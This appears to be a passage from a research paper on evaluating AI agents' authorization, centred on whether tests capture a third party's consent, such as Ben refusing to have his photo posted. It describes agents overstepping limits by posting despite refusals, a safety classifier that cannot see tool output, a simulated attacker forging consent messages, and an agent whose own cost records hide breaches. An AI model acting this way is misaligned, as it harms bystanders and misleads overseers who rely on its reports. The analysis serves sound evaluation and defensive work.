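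According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model had improved at finishing tasks that earlier ones gave up on. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was hard to keep an agent within its permitted scope while still letting it push through obstacles. Scoring only finished albums would favour an agent that goes ahead despite Ben's refusal, while counting only breaches would favour one that never posts. The news reports give no breach rates for GPT-6.1 Astra, so outsiders can't judge how far it fell short.

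### Consent from people other than the user

Nearly all of these tests are about what the user authorized. Suppose Ana tells her agent to post the whole album after Ben has refused to have his photo posted. An authorization contract would list "the album is online" under C. Posting Ben's photo would not appear under O, because Ana asked for it. An agent that published the photo would therefore complete the task without a breach and receive the best possible score.

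Other tests share this gap. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) has a scoring guide that covers earlier approvals, how vague the request was and whether anyone can undo the action. An agent isn't penalized for exceeding its instructions if the user explicitly ratifies this during the session. That is reasonable for Ana's own files, but for the album, the score would also have to depend on who gave the approval.

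A test of loyalty can reward an agent for ignoring Ben. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) examines agents that deal with another party on their principal's behalf. One of its prompts describes the other party as "an adversarial stranger" and tells the agent that nothing the stranger says overrides the principal's instructions. This is good advice for bargaining over a price, but an agent that followed it when writing to Ben would disregard his refusal.

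Anthropic's classifier has a similar limitation for a different reason. It reads the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the text that tools return, because an attacker could have planted instructions in it. If Ben refused by email, his message would reach the agent through a tool, so the classifier wouldn't read it. Some of its rules protect other people, for example by blocking changes to shared jobs that the agent didn't create. But these rules don't depend on whether those people consent.

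The closest existing work is on privacy. *Searching for Privacy Risks in LLM Agents via Simulation* (2025) simulates one agent that holds information about a person and another that tries to obtain it. The researchers improved the defending agent's instructions over several rounds, and these came to require a direct message of consent from the person the information is about, not just the requester's claim that this person had agreed. The attacking agent's instructions then came to include forging such a message. This covers the case in which Ana answers for Ben, and adds one in which somebody impersonates him. But the aim is to find leaks, so an agent could do well by never sharing anything.

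*SovereignPA-Bench* (2026) includes consent constraints, but it tests a user-owned personal agent that deals with a platform on the user's behalf. No published benchmark appears to keep the principal's instruction fixed while varying only a third party's consent. Jenkins and colleagues still list the question of whose consent should govern an agent's effects on bystanders as open.

Researchers could build such a test by adding a fourth element to the authorization contract,

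𝒜 = (I, C, O, H),

where H lists each person with a claim, what they have allowed, and how they will answer if the agent writes to them. Ana's instruction would stay the same while Ben's entry went through the six cases in the first table. The test should report breaches of Ana's authorization and of Ben's claim separately. Otherwise an agent that always obeys Ana and always ignores Ben might get a respectable average.

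A simulated Ben with scripted answers can't show whether the agent pressures people, because his answers don't depend on how the agent asks. To test for pressure, the researchers could recruit volunteers and randomly assign each to receive either a plain request or one written by the agent. If 60 per cent agree to the plain request and 95 per cent to the agent's, about thirty people in each group would usually be enough to detect the difference. The researchers would then have to read the agent's messages to check for pressure, since better information can also make people more willing to agree.

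### Testing the record as well as the agent

The models in these tests are all language models, whose limits come from their training, their instructions and the filters around them. None has an explicit cost like c_Ben, so AuthorizationBench's 19.2 per cent does not estimate how often an agent with such a cost and a zero budget would exceed its authorization.

The results are more informative about the component of that agent that reads Ben's messages and updates x_Ben. This component will probably have to be a language model, because Ben writes in ordinary language. Pochampally's results with written rules suggest that a model can apply a clear record reliably. Anthropic's results suggest that it is harder to decide whether a vague remark covers a particular action, and the update rule depends on that decision.

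Suppose the model mistakes one refusal in twenty for a yes. Ben refuses 40 per cent of the time, so the agent will publish his photo against his wishes in 2 per cent of albums. Each time, x_Ben will be "yes" and the agent will record a cost of zero. A tester who adds up the recorded costs will find no breaches. To find them, the tester has to compare what the agent posted with a separate list of what Ben actually agreed to, which the agent can neither read nor change.
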